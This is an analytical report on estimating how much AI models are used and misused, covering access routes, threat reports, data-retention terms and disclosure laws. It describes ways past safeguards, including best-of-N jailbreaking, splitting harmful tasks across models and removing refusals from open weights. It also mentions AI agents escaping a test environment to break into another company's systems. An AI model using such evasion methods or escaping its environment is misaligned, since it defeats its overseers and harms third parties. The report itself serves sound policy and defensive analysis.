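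The inventory should list K3 as a separate model, with its own measured capability and users, because its test results matter more than its origins for an estimate of what people can do today. Its origins matter more for forecasts of how far open-weight models will trail closed ones, since a developer that depends on Claude's answers would fall further behind if Anthropic managed to cut off its access.

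## Estimating exposure to misuse

Misuse exposure needs a separate estimate for each kind of harm. For one kind on one route, the basic calculation multiplies four terms:

extra harmful events = users on the route × share who attempt the harm × share of attempts not stopped × added help over the best alternative

The added help is how much more likely an attempt is to succeed with the model than with the best other model or tool the person could have used.

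Suppose 10 million people use a model through one route, and one in 100,000 of them tries to break into a company's network in a given year, for a total of 100 attempts. If safeguards block the model's help in 80% of those attempts, the other 20 get it. Suppose those 20 attempts succeed 45% of the time with the model and would succeed 30% of the time with the best alternative. The added help is then 15 percentage points, and the model causes three extra break-ins a year.

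Those three break-ins are the model's marginal risk, a measure that some developers' safety policies use. Misuse exposure is larger because it includes attempts that another model could have helped just as well. If the model makes a real difference to half of the 20 attempts, compared with using no AI, exposure is 10 assisted attempts a year. If a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the marginal risk falls to zero, but exposure stays at 10 unless the attackers switch.

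The four terms differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| Term | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users on the route | Company counts, surveys, revenue | Leaves out people using stolen logins |
| Share who attempt the harm | Banned accounts, threat reports, crime figures | Mostly judgement, since undetected attempts leave no record |
| Share of attempts not stopped | Tests of the safeguards | Real attackers may be more persistent than testers |
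| Added help | Trials with and without the model | Few trials, and the best alternative keeps changing |

Most of the uncertainty usually comes from the second term. If the share of users who attempt a break-in could be ten times higher or lower than one in 100,000, the estimate ranges from 0.3 to 30 extra break-ins a year. Knowing the user count to within 10% rather than 30% would hardly narrow that range.

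*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a related method for developers, called an uplift model. The developer estimates the risk if it doesn't release an AI model, then the risk if it does, with safeguards in place. The difference is the risk the AI model adds. The developer measures the safeguards by how long someone would have to spend finding a way around them, then estimates how many people would spend that long.

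Modelling a safeguard by how long it takes to defeat is often more realistic than assuming it stops a fixed percentage of misusers. Suppose 100 people would give up after 10 hours and another 10 would keep going for 200 hours. A safeguard that takes 50 hours to defeat stops the first group but not the second. However, the number of people willing to spend 200 hours is still a judgement, so the largest source of uncertainty remains.

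### People who try the next route

An analyst can add up the results for several routes only if people give up when a safeguard stops them, but a determined person tries the next route.

Suppose three routes stop 90%, 90% and 50% of attempts. On average, 23% of attempts get through. But if the routes are independent, the chance that all three stop the same person is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 40%, so someone who tries all three gets through about 60% of the time. With 100 would-be attackers starting on each route, 70 of the 300 get help if nobody switches, and about 179 do if everybody tries every route.

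The routes probably aren't independent. Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic's own API serve the same Claude models, for example, so a trick that fails on one may well fail on the other. With these three block rates, between 50% and 70% of determined people must get through. The lower limit is the share who get through on the weakest route, and the upper limit is the sum of the shares for all three routes. Even the lower limit is more than twice the average.

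The weakest route also matters most for deciding where to improve safeguards. If the two stronger routes raised their block rates from 90% to 99%, about 51% of determined people would still get through. If the weakest route went from 50% to 90% instead, only 27% would. Once someone has removed the refusals from a downloadable model, it blocks nobody, and the capability gap between it and the hosted models becomes the important factor.

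For that reason, the estimate should use the most helpful model each person can reach. Suppose either strict route gives access to a model that adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success, while the lax route gives access to a weaker model that adds only 10. About 19% of determined people get through on a strict route, and another 40.5% or so get through only on the lax one. The average gain is then 0.19 × 30 + 0.405 × 10, or just under 10 points. Assuming that all 60% who get through gain the full 30 points would give about 18, nearly twice as high.

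Repeated attempts on a single route also raise the chance that one succeeds. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. If a safeguard stops 99% of requests and each variation is independent, an attacker who sends 300 variations gets at least one answer 95% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the variations are similar, and the developer may close the account first. Still, a formula that counts people or projects shouldn't use a per-request block rate.

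One solution is to divide would-be attackers into groups. If 90% give up after one refusal and 10% try all three routes, about 27% get through, not much above the simple average. But the determined 10% may also be the most skilled, and for serious harms they may matter more than the other 90%.

### Combining models that are safe on their own

A person can also use several models for different parts of one task. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied people who split a harmful task between two models. A capable model with good safeguards does the difficult but harmless-looking parts, and a weaker model with poor safeguards does the easy but openly malicious parts. In experiments on insecure code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets, the combinations succeeded much more often than either model alone.

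The capable model may therefore contribute to the harm without producing a harmful answer. Its safeguards are unlikely to stop requests that look harmless, so for this kind of misuse the third term of the formula may be close to 100%, even if the model does well in ordinary refusal tests.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines the misuse rate as the share of a set of malicious tasks that a model completes accurately under attack. It measures the added help as misuse uplift, which is the improvement on the same tasks when a weak model without safeguards can use a strong model that has them. If the weak model completes 20 of 100 tasks alone and 45 with the strong model's help, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

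Measuring uplift by comparing a strong model with a weak one only works if the tasks are hard. If the weak model completes 95 of 100 tasks, the strong one can add at most five points, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that it never adds much. The weak model also needs to be the best one that attackers can get. An uplift measured against a 2024 open-weight model would be too high for 2026, when people can download much better ones.

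Misuse that combines several models is also hard to count. If two models materially help with one break-in, the break-in belongs in each model's exposure, but adding the two figures counts it twice. There may also be nothing suspicious in either developer's records, because one has only a series of ordinary technical questions and the other has no record at all if the attacker ran its model on a private machine.

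### Threat reports as data

Threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they have found and stopped, are the main public evidence of who tries to misuse AI models and for what. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These include cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns, weapons-related misuse and the distillation cases described earlier.

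Anthropic states that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report therefore can't be used to estimate how common each type of misuse is on the service. A developer that banned 5,000 accounts for romance scams and three for espionage might publish two cases of each, because many romance scams are alike.

Each case also yields several possible counts of organisations. Anthropic says that a group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly fifty organisations, but it describes successful intrusions at only three. In another case, it identified more than 20 organisations in a Russian-speaking actor's "operational planning, reconnaissance, and live operations". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reported that this campaign had "hit" more than 20 organisations. An analyst who used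 that figure as a count of break-ins would include organisations that the actor had only scanned or planned to attack.

One break-in can also have many victims. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This could count as one harmful event or about 200, one for each victim, so estimators have to define "harmful event" before counting.

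The reports' evidence is weakest on how much help the AI added. Anthropic tries to judge how much faster, wider or deeper an operation became with AI, and says that several of these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That may well be true, but the best alternative to Claude today is another AI model, not last year's hacking team. Anthropic notes that anyone can download attack frameworks that reproduce much of the software these groups used to direct their agents, and one hacktivist's agents checked findings from several AI models. The report is good evidence that AI helped these people, but much weaker evidence that they needed Claude.

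Some attackers are not among the route's users, although the formula assumes they all are. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. The group failed, but a count of a restricted model's approved users would miss such attempts, so the estimate needs a separate line for outsiders, with its own number of attempts.

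OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also publish threat reports, and each chooses its own cases and definition of an actor. Adding the reports together can count the same operation twice. For example, Anthropic says the Russian-speaking actor it calls GTG-20006 infected hotel guests' devices using a method that Microsoft had already reported in July as CaptiveCrunch. A search for matching names would have missed the connection.

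Public incident databases rely mostly on news stories and submissions. They can include harm from privately run models, which developers' logs miss. But victims often don't know whether the person who defrauded them used AI, and companies may not disclose break-ins. Entries may also increase because journalists are paying more attention to AI. Databases and logs can both establish that a type of misuse exists and give a minimum number of cases, but neither gives the share of users who attempt it.

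### Reading a zero

Anthropic's September report says that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved the Fable or Mythos models. Entering a zero in the formula on that basis would be a mistake.

Suppose a developer checks *n* accounts using a method that would detect any misuse, and finds none. If the true rate of misuse were 3/*n*, the developer would expect to find three cases, and the chance of finding none would be about 5%. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as an approximate upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three. For a million accounts, the limit is three per million.

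No developer recognises all misuse, so the number of accounts has to be multiplied by the detection rate:

upper limit = 3 / (n × detection rate)

If the developer would catch only 10% of misusers and finds none in a million accounts, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per million, at 95% confidence. If it would catch only 1%, the rate could be as high as 300 per million. Finding one case instead of none raises these upper limits to about 47 and 470 per million.

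A developer can estimate its detection rate by having testers misuse accounts in realistic ways and checking how many it flags. This estimate is probably too high, because testers are unlikely to be as careful as a spy who wants to keep the account for a year.

Anthropic's report contains two versions of the zero. The broad one covers only published cases, which Anthropic selected, so the rule of three doesn't apply to it. The narrower one appears in the section on cyber operations, which says that Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. The rule is closer to being applicable there, but applying it would still require the number of accounts and the detection rate.

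The zero also has several possible explanations. Anthropic points to the safeguards, which probably did help. But Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was unavailable for part of that month, so customers had it for less than three of the nine months the report covers. Criminals may also have preferred cheaper models. An attacker who started with Fable could also appear in the records as an Opus user, because Opus answers some of the requests that Fable blocks.

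The detection rate also differs by route. If 500,000 of a million accounts reach the model through a host that shares no data with the developer, the developer has checked only the other 500,000. At 10% detection, the upper limit is then 60 per million for those accounts, and the developer can't set one for the rest.

### Who could look for misuse on Amazon Bedrock

The terms for Claude on Bedrock changed several times in 2026, and each change affected which company could detect misuse.

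| Date | Models | Where the text went | Who could review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2026 | All Claude models | Stayed within AWS | Not Anthropic |
| 9 June | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Shared with Anthropic, kept up to 30 days | Anthropic |
| By September | Fable models | Kept by AWS, up to 30 days | AWS |
| Late November, for eligible customers | Fable models | Customer's own cloud storage | The customer |

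For earlier models, such as Opus 4.8, the model's developer never saw customers' text. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that this guarantee got Bedrock through many companies' legal and security reviews. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched with only one permitted data setting, which AWS named "provider_data_share". Opus 4.8 kept its old terms, even for requests it answered after Fable had blocked them.

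Anthropic's support page said that data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS, but AWS's launch post warned that it would leave. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* suggested that both could be true if the data stayed on AWS's machines and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. For an estimate of misuse, who could read the data matters more than where it was stored.

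Securosis also explained the privacy objection. Customers had chosen Bedrock as a neutral party between them and the developers, and now Anthropic would be handling their data too. They would have to revise contracts, update their lists of companies that process personal data, and reconsider the legal basis for each use. The CLOUD Act could also let the US government demand text held by a US company, a particular worry in Europe. InfoQ quotes a German user who called the change a "deal breaker", and another who couldn't legally share health data without a separate agreement with Anthropic.

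Some of the anger was about the rollout. The new setting appeared on the same day as the models, with no warning to security teams. A single command switched it on for a whole account, and AWS didn't initially publish instructions for blocking it across an organisation, according to Securosis.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking or an espionage campaign spread over several accounts. A thief using a company's stolen API key may also send requests that look ordinary individually. A system that checks each request and immediately deletes it would miss these patterns. Anthropic said it wouldn't train on the data. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic also expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors didn't follow.

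The safety argument for keeping text for some time is convincing, but it is less convincing on the exact terms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never argued that the period had to be 30 days. An attacker who spread an operation over two months would leave at most half of it in the records at any time. The safety argument also did not require Anthropic itself to search the records, at least for patterns within Bedrock.

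Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* shows a Bedrock user in early July turning on text sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5. By 1 September, according to Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS kept the text for review and Fable 5.1 didn't require users to share it with Anthropic. In early November, AWS was keeping all Fable traffic but, for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, only the traffic its classifiers flagged. AWS can therefore search past Fable traffic for patterns its classifiers missed, but it can't do this for those OpenAI models.

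Some large customers didn't want staff at AWS or Anthropic to read their text, so Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves the text in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic temporarily let eligible customers use Fable with no retention, and a public beta of the system followed in late November. The customer holds the encryption keys, and automated software scans the text for signs of serious misuse. On Bedrock, AWS runs that software and the data stays in AWS's environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

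The software sends its alerts to the customer. This works well when an outsider has stolen a key or an employee is misusing the model, since the customer has every reason to stop it. If the customer is the attacker, though, the alert warns them that they have been detected. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the data behind it. Anthropic could count these alerts, but it can't tell how many are false alarms unless customers report what they find. If it received 1,000 alerts, there might be 20 real cases or 600.

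OpenAI has been testing a similar system. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that the system would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or answers.

These changes make trends in Anthropic's misuse figures hard to interpret. Anthropic could look for misuse of Fable on Bedrock under the June terms but not under the terms that replaced them, so its count of cases there could rise and then fall even if customers' behavior didn't change. The effect on its total could be large, because cloud providers brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. On some of them, however, such as Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic still holds usage data. AWS can look for patterns across Bedrock accounts, but if someone splits an operation between Bedrock and Anthropic's API, each company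 sees only part of it.

### Estimating the actors nobody has found

Capture-recapture, the method suggested earlier for false accounts, can also estimate how many malicious actors a developer and a host have both missed, based on the overlap between their lists of such actors. No company has published lists suitable for this, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose the developer has found 60 actors, the host has found 40, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88. The developer found 12 of the host's 40, or 30%, so the earlier calculation gives a total of 60 / 0.3 = 200. That simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use Chapman's formula:

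total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) / (overlap + 1) − 1

Here the result is 61 × 41 / 13 − 1, or about 191. The two companies have therefore missed about 103 actors, more than they have found. The 95% range is wide, from about 117 to 265, because few actors are on both lists.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an actor more likely to be on the other. Companies break this assumption whenever they share leads. Suppose the developer tells the host about 10 actors that the host had missed, and the host then finds them in its own records. The host's list grows to 50 and the overlap to 22. Chapman's formula now gives 61 × 51 / 23 − 1, or about 134. The estimate has fallen by 57, although the number of actors hasn't changed and the two companies together have still found 88.

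Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate. This helps stop attacks, but it means an analyst can't simply compare two companies' final lists. Each company needs to record how it first found each actor, so that the analyst can remove any that the other company reported to it. Leads from a third party, such as a police force that warned both companies, cause the same problem and are harder to trace.

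Other errors make the estimate too high. If the companies use different names for the same actor, the analyst may miss some matches. With nine matches instead of 12, the estimate rises from 191 to 249. Actors who use only one company's service are a more serious problem. Under the current Bedrock terms, someone who uses Claude only through Bedrock has almost no chance of appearing on a list that Anthropic makes from its own logs. The method works best for actors who use both routes, and the analyst needs separate estimates for those who use only one.

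The overlap also provides the detection rate needed to interpret a finding of no misuse. If the developer catches 30% of malicious actors and finds none using a new model in a million accounts, the upper limit is 10 malicious actors per million accounts. Shared leads distort this limit too. With the 10 extra actors on the host's list, the developer appears to catch 22 of 50, or 44%, and the limit falls to about seven per million, although the developer is no better at finding misuse.

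## What the law makes developers and cloud providers disclose

Companies chose to publish most of the figures used so far, but laws in Europe, the United States and China also require some disclosures. As of December 2026, the required disclosures mostly covered how a company built a model and manages its risks, with very little on how many people use the model or how they access it.

### The EU AI Act

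The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the "provider", which usually means the developer and not the cloud provider. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations) to train. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including testing for risks and reporting serious incidents.

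The European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026) classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 290 days. The Commission is reviewing this threshold.

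A developer whose model has high impact capabilities must notify the European Commission, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the EU AI Act. These notices can help an estimator list models, but a notice based on training compute doesn't have to include information about users.

The number of users matters only when the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk by decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Two of these criteria, quoted in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), concern reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once the model has been "made available" to at least 10,000 registered businesses based in the EU. It must also consider the number of registered end users, for which the Annex sets no threshold. A model that reaches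 10,000 businesses meets one criterion but isn't automatically classed as a systemic risk.

The number of businesses with access to a model is ambiguous when a host also offers it. Suppose 6,000 EU businesses are registered for a developer's API, and a host offers the same model to another 30,000 EU business accounts, of which 2,500 have used it. The total is 6,000 if only the developer's registrations count, 8,500 if the host's actual users are added, or 36,000 if all the host's accounts are added. The word "available" supports the largest figure, but the criterion doesn't specify whether a business has to be registered with the developer or the host.

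The best frontier models almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the Commission can classify them without knowing how many people use them. The reach criteria matter mainly for popular models trained with less computing.

Röttger and colleagues, writing as outside experts, propose that developers above certain thresholds report monthly user counts to the enforcement authority. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They worry mainly that bias could gradually shift opinion across millions of users, and they argue that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes. The counts would still help estimate misuse. The Commission has not endorsed the proposal.

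The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on developers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date may be when the requests were announced, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner.

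One set of requests covered safety and security, including how companies monitor models already on the market. According to Mondaq, the other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead reports that more than 30 companies replied about safety and security, and that Chinese companies were among those asked. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so it's unclear how many had to explain their monitoring.

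These requests could eventually produce data on use. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance, and the Commission could easily extend a question about monitoring to hosts. But it has not published the replies, and each request produces a single answer rather than a regular series.

### State and federal rules in the United States

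California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish a report on each new model, covering details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

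California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that SB 53 did not require a report, because its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A count based on California's mandatory reports would therefore omit this incident.

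New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028.

The US House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would apply similar duties nationwide. It would require developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or substantially modify one. Releasing a model's weights could count as a substantial modification if it called for a new risk assessment. Adding another cloud host probably wouldn't count unless it significantly changed the risk.

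Developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The definition includes loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt, so it would be more likely than California's to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Large developers would also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. From 2028 the Under Secretary would give Congress an annual report with anonymised incident totals.

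The bill was far from becoming law. A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows only that it was introduced and referred to committees on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a revision on 19 November that would let stronger state laws remain in force, but the full text had not appeared ten days later. If the bill doesn't pass before a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

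### Registration in China and customer checks in the United States

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to register a service before offering it to the public if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company submits a security assessment, and the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of registered services and the companies behind them. A product that calls a registered model through an API needs a simpler local registration and must display the model's name and registration number.

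That display rule is unusually helpful for an inventory because it links a product to the model it uses. But the public lists don't give user numbers, and a company's purely internal use is exempt. The lists also omit foreign models that people in China reach through resellers, because the developers don't offer those models there.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the real owners of corporate customers. Cloud providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended in January 2025, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the requirement to report training.

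Even as proposed, the rule might have missed most use of hosted models. It covered rented computing on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who only sends prompts to a model the host has already set up may not be renting that kind of service. The November 2026 remote-access rule uses licences, not general identity checks, to address the ownership of customers who rent chips abroad.

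### The rules side by side

As in the inventory, "not checked" means that a public document may well have the answer.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who reports | What | To whom | How often | Public? | Use through hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force | Providers of general-purpose models | Systemic-risk notices, technical documents, serious incidents | European Commission | When a duty arises, or on request | Training-data summaries; most other material is not | No separate report from hosts |
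| California SB 53: in force | Frontier developers | Model reports, incidents; frameworks and internal-use risks from large developers | Public and Office of Emergency Services | At launch; after incidents; every three months for internal use | Frameworks and model reports only | Not counted |
| New York RAISE Act: effective January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety disclosures, incidents | Public and state oversight office | Not checked | Safety disclosures | Not checked |
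| Illinois SB 315: audits from 2028 | Frontier developers | Independent compliance audits, among other duties | Not checked | Audits annually | Not checked | Not checked |
| FRONTIER Act: proposed | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Model reports, incidents, internal-use risks, audits | Public and Under Secretary of Commerce | At launch; within 72 hours for incidents; every three months for internal use | Model reports and redacted audits | Not counted |
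| China's registration: in force | Companies offering services to the public | Security assessment and service details | Cyberspace Administration and its local offices | Before launch | Names of services and companies | Products register separately |
| US customer checks: proposed 2024, not final by January 2025 | Cloud providers | Checks on foreign customers; large training runs | Commerce Department | Annual certification; after a covered training run | No | Doubtful for model access alone |

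### The figures that no rule collects

None of these rules appears to require regular figures on how much use comes through each access route, how many users developers share, or how capable a model is when a host serves it. This conclusion is firmest for the EU, California and the FRONTIER Act. For New York and Illinois, it is based on published summaries and on the similarity between state laws, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls "closely related".

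Some laws provide partial information about how people access models. The AI Act requires a model's technical documentation to list its methods of distribution, so the Commission can learn that Claude is available through a cloud provider, but not how much use goes through that provider. Securities law led Anthropic to disclose its combined sales through cloud providers in its prospectus, but this figure is in dollars, covers one company and is not split by country. The Digital Services Act produces user counts, but for ChatGPT they cover only its search feature.

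Each company reports only on its own models, so even perfect user counts from every developer would leave the overlap unknown.

The disclosure rules come closest to meeting an estimator's needs on delivered capability. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to tell the AI Office which versions they offer and how the safeguards differ. An honest description would distinguish Fable from Mythos. But the developer is responsible for the description, so it might not reveal that a host had quantised the model or changed what happens to a blocked request.

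The FRONTIER Act's public model report would cover only "generally applicable" restrictions, so a developer could leave out restrictions specific to one host or customer group. A developer could also delay the public report on a confidential release made for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary. The government would then know about some restricted programmes before outside estimators did.

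### Who counts as the provider

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Anthropic, not AWS, is therefore the provider of Claude on Bedrock, even though AWS holds the logs and Anthropic can't see them. On Foundry, Anthropic operates the models and holds the usage data, so it could give the Commission much fuller answers about use there. A drop in a developer's reported incidents could simply be the result of customers moving to a cloud where the developer can't see the logs.

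The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. Its definition of "deploy" covers making a frontier model available to others, which is what a host does, but only the developer that trained the model has to publish a model report and report incidents. The 72-hour period for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns enough to believe one has happened, so it may never start if the host doesn't tell the developer.

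The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that means more than 10²⁶. Someone could remove the model's refusals with 10²¹ operations, one hundred-thousandth of that amount, without having to disclose anything to the Commission under this test. Compute is therefore a poor guide to which modified models matter for misuse. A test based on changes in a model's behaviour, proposed in another study in the same collection as Röttger and colleagues' paper, would suit this purpose better.

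The FRONTIER Act adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning when deciding whether a model passes 10²⁶ operations. On a broad reading, a small firm that slightly fine-tunes a large open-weight model has trained a frontier model and must publish its own report. Two reports would then describe nearly the same model, and an estimator could count it twice. On a narrow reading, only the firm's own computing counts, and the modified version may have no report.

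A company can also become a provider without training a model. If a developer clearly excludes use of its model in the EU and a German company builds the model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat the German company as the model's provider. It would then have to produce documents about a training process it never observed.

Users can also be counted twice when they reach a model through more than one product or host. A business with accounts on both Bedrock and Foundry could count twice towards the EU's threshold of 10,000 business users. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, as well as developers, report incidents, so the Under Secretary would have to match reports of the same incident before publishing a total.

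### The case against wider reporting

Industry's main objection is cost. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports the argument of Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses and could drive some services out of a state. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of reporting users by route.

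That cost should be modest for the largest companies, because they already meter use for billing. Thresholds can exempt small firms. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its heavier duties for larger developers and give the lightest ones to companies that only use other firms' AI tools, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Complying with different definitions in each state would still be expensive, and the differences would make the figures harder to add up. At the same event as Schruers, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested building a national law on the strongest state protections, which could address both problems.

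Trade secrets are a stronger objection. Goyal and colleagues describe companies citing confidentiality and privacy to resist auditors' requests for access. A table of tokens by host and country would show competitors where a developer is strong and which cloud provider it depends on. A regulator could keep the exact figures confidential and publish ranges some months later, although these would be less useful to estimators who need current data.

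Someone would also have to check the figures. In simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and computing power could sometimes make up for limited access to a model's internals. Access mattered most when the task was to detect whether a developer had falsified a model's answers. Their tests didn't involve usage records, but an auditor who sees only a developer's summary of those records would probably have similar trouble detecting whether it was false. Access to a sample of the underlying bills would help the auditor check the summary.

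A count by route doesn't require prompts or customers' names, and privacy is a good reason not to collect them. Counting the users that several developers share is harder because somebody has to match accounts. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies learn how many email addresses their lists share without showing each other the lists. If they have 40 million and 25 million accounts and 10 million addresses match, the combined total is 55 million. People who use a different address for each service would still be counted twice.

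Collected data can also leak. A list of organisations with access to Mythos would help anyone looking for a login to steal, and a database of customers' identities and payment details would be an even more obvious target. The 2024 proposal would have left identity records with the cloud providers, and the FRONTIER Act would let only staff with a specific need see incident and risk reports. Regulators could collect usage totals and withhold very small ones, since a count of two approved organisations in a small country might identify both. But withholding them would hide some of the smallest groups with access to the most capable models, and those counts matter most in estimating the hardest attacks.

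## Combining the parts into one estimate

Model X is an invented AI model, and all the figures for it below are invented too. In one week of November 2026, its developer's logs contain 10 billion requests. They cover the developer's own app and API, and one cloud service on which the developer runs the model itself. Other hosts keep their own logs, and the available evidence suggests that they carry between 20% and 40% of all official use:

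official total = requests the developer sees / (1 − hosts' share)

If hosts handle 20% of all requests, the developer's 10 billion a week is the other 80%, so the total is 10 / 0.8, or 12.5 billion. If they handle 40%, the total is 10 / 0.6, or 16.7 billion. Adding 20% or 40% to the developer's count would give only 12 or 14 billion, which is too low because the hosts' percentages are shares of the total.

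Resellers' customers make 1% to 5% of these requests, or 0.13 to 0.83 billion. These requests are already in official logs, so the estimator moves them to the customers' countries without changing the world total.

People also use an open-weight model similar to Model X. Two hosts report 0.4 billion requests a week for it, and nobody knows how many more run on private machines. This figure is listed separately from the total for Model X because it covers a different model and is incomplete.

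### Simulating the total

The range of 12.5 to 16.7 billion does not allow for any error in the developer's count. Software sometimes resends a failed request, which could make the count wrong. If the count could be 5% too high or too low, the total could be anywhere from 11.9 to 17.5 billion, but it reaches either end only if both inputs are at their limits.

Countries have a similar problem when they estimate their greenhouse gas emissions from many incomplete records. Guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the IPCC's *Uncertainties*, describes a method called Monte Carlo simulation, which has four steps:

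1. The analyst gives each input a range, decides how likely the values within it are, and notes which inputs are linked. For Model X, all developer counts from 9.5 to 10.5 billion are equally likely, and so are all host shares from 20% to 40%.
2. A computer picks a random value for each input, such as 9.8 billion and 33%.
3. It calculates the total, in this case 9.8 / 0.67, or 14.6 billion.
4. It stores the result and repeats the process, usually thousands of times, until the average and the spread settle down.

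For Model X, the simulation's median is 14.3 billion, and the middle 90% of results are between 12.5 and 16.5 billion. Its estimate for resale is about 0.43 billion, with a 90% range of 0.17 to 0.71 billion.

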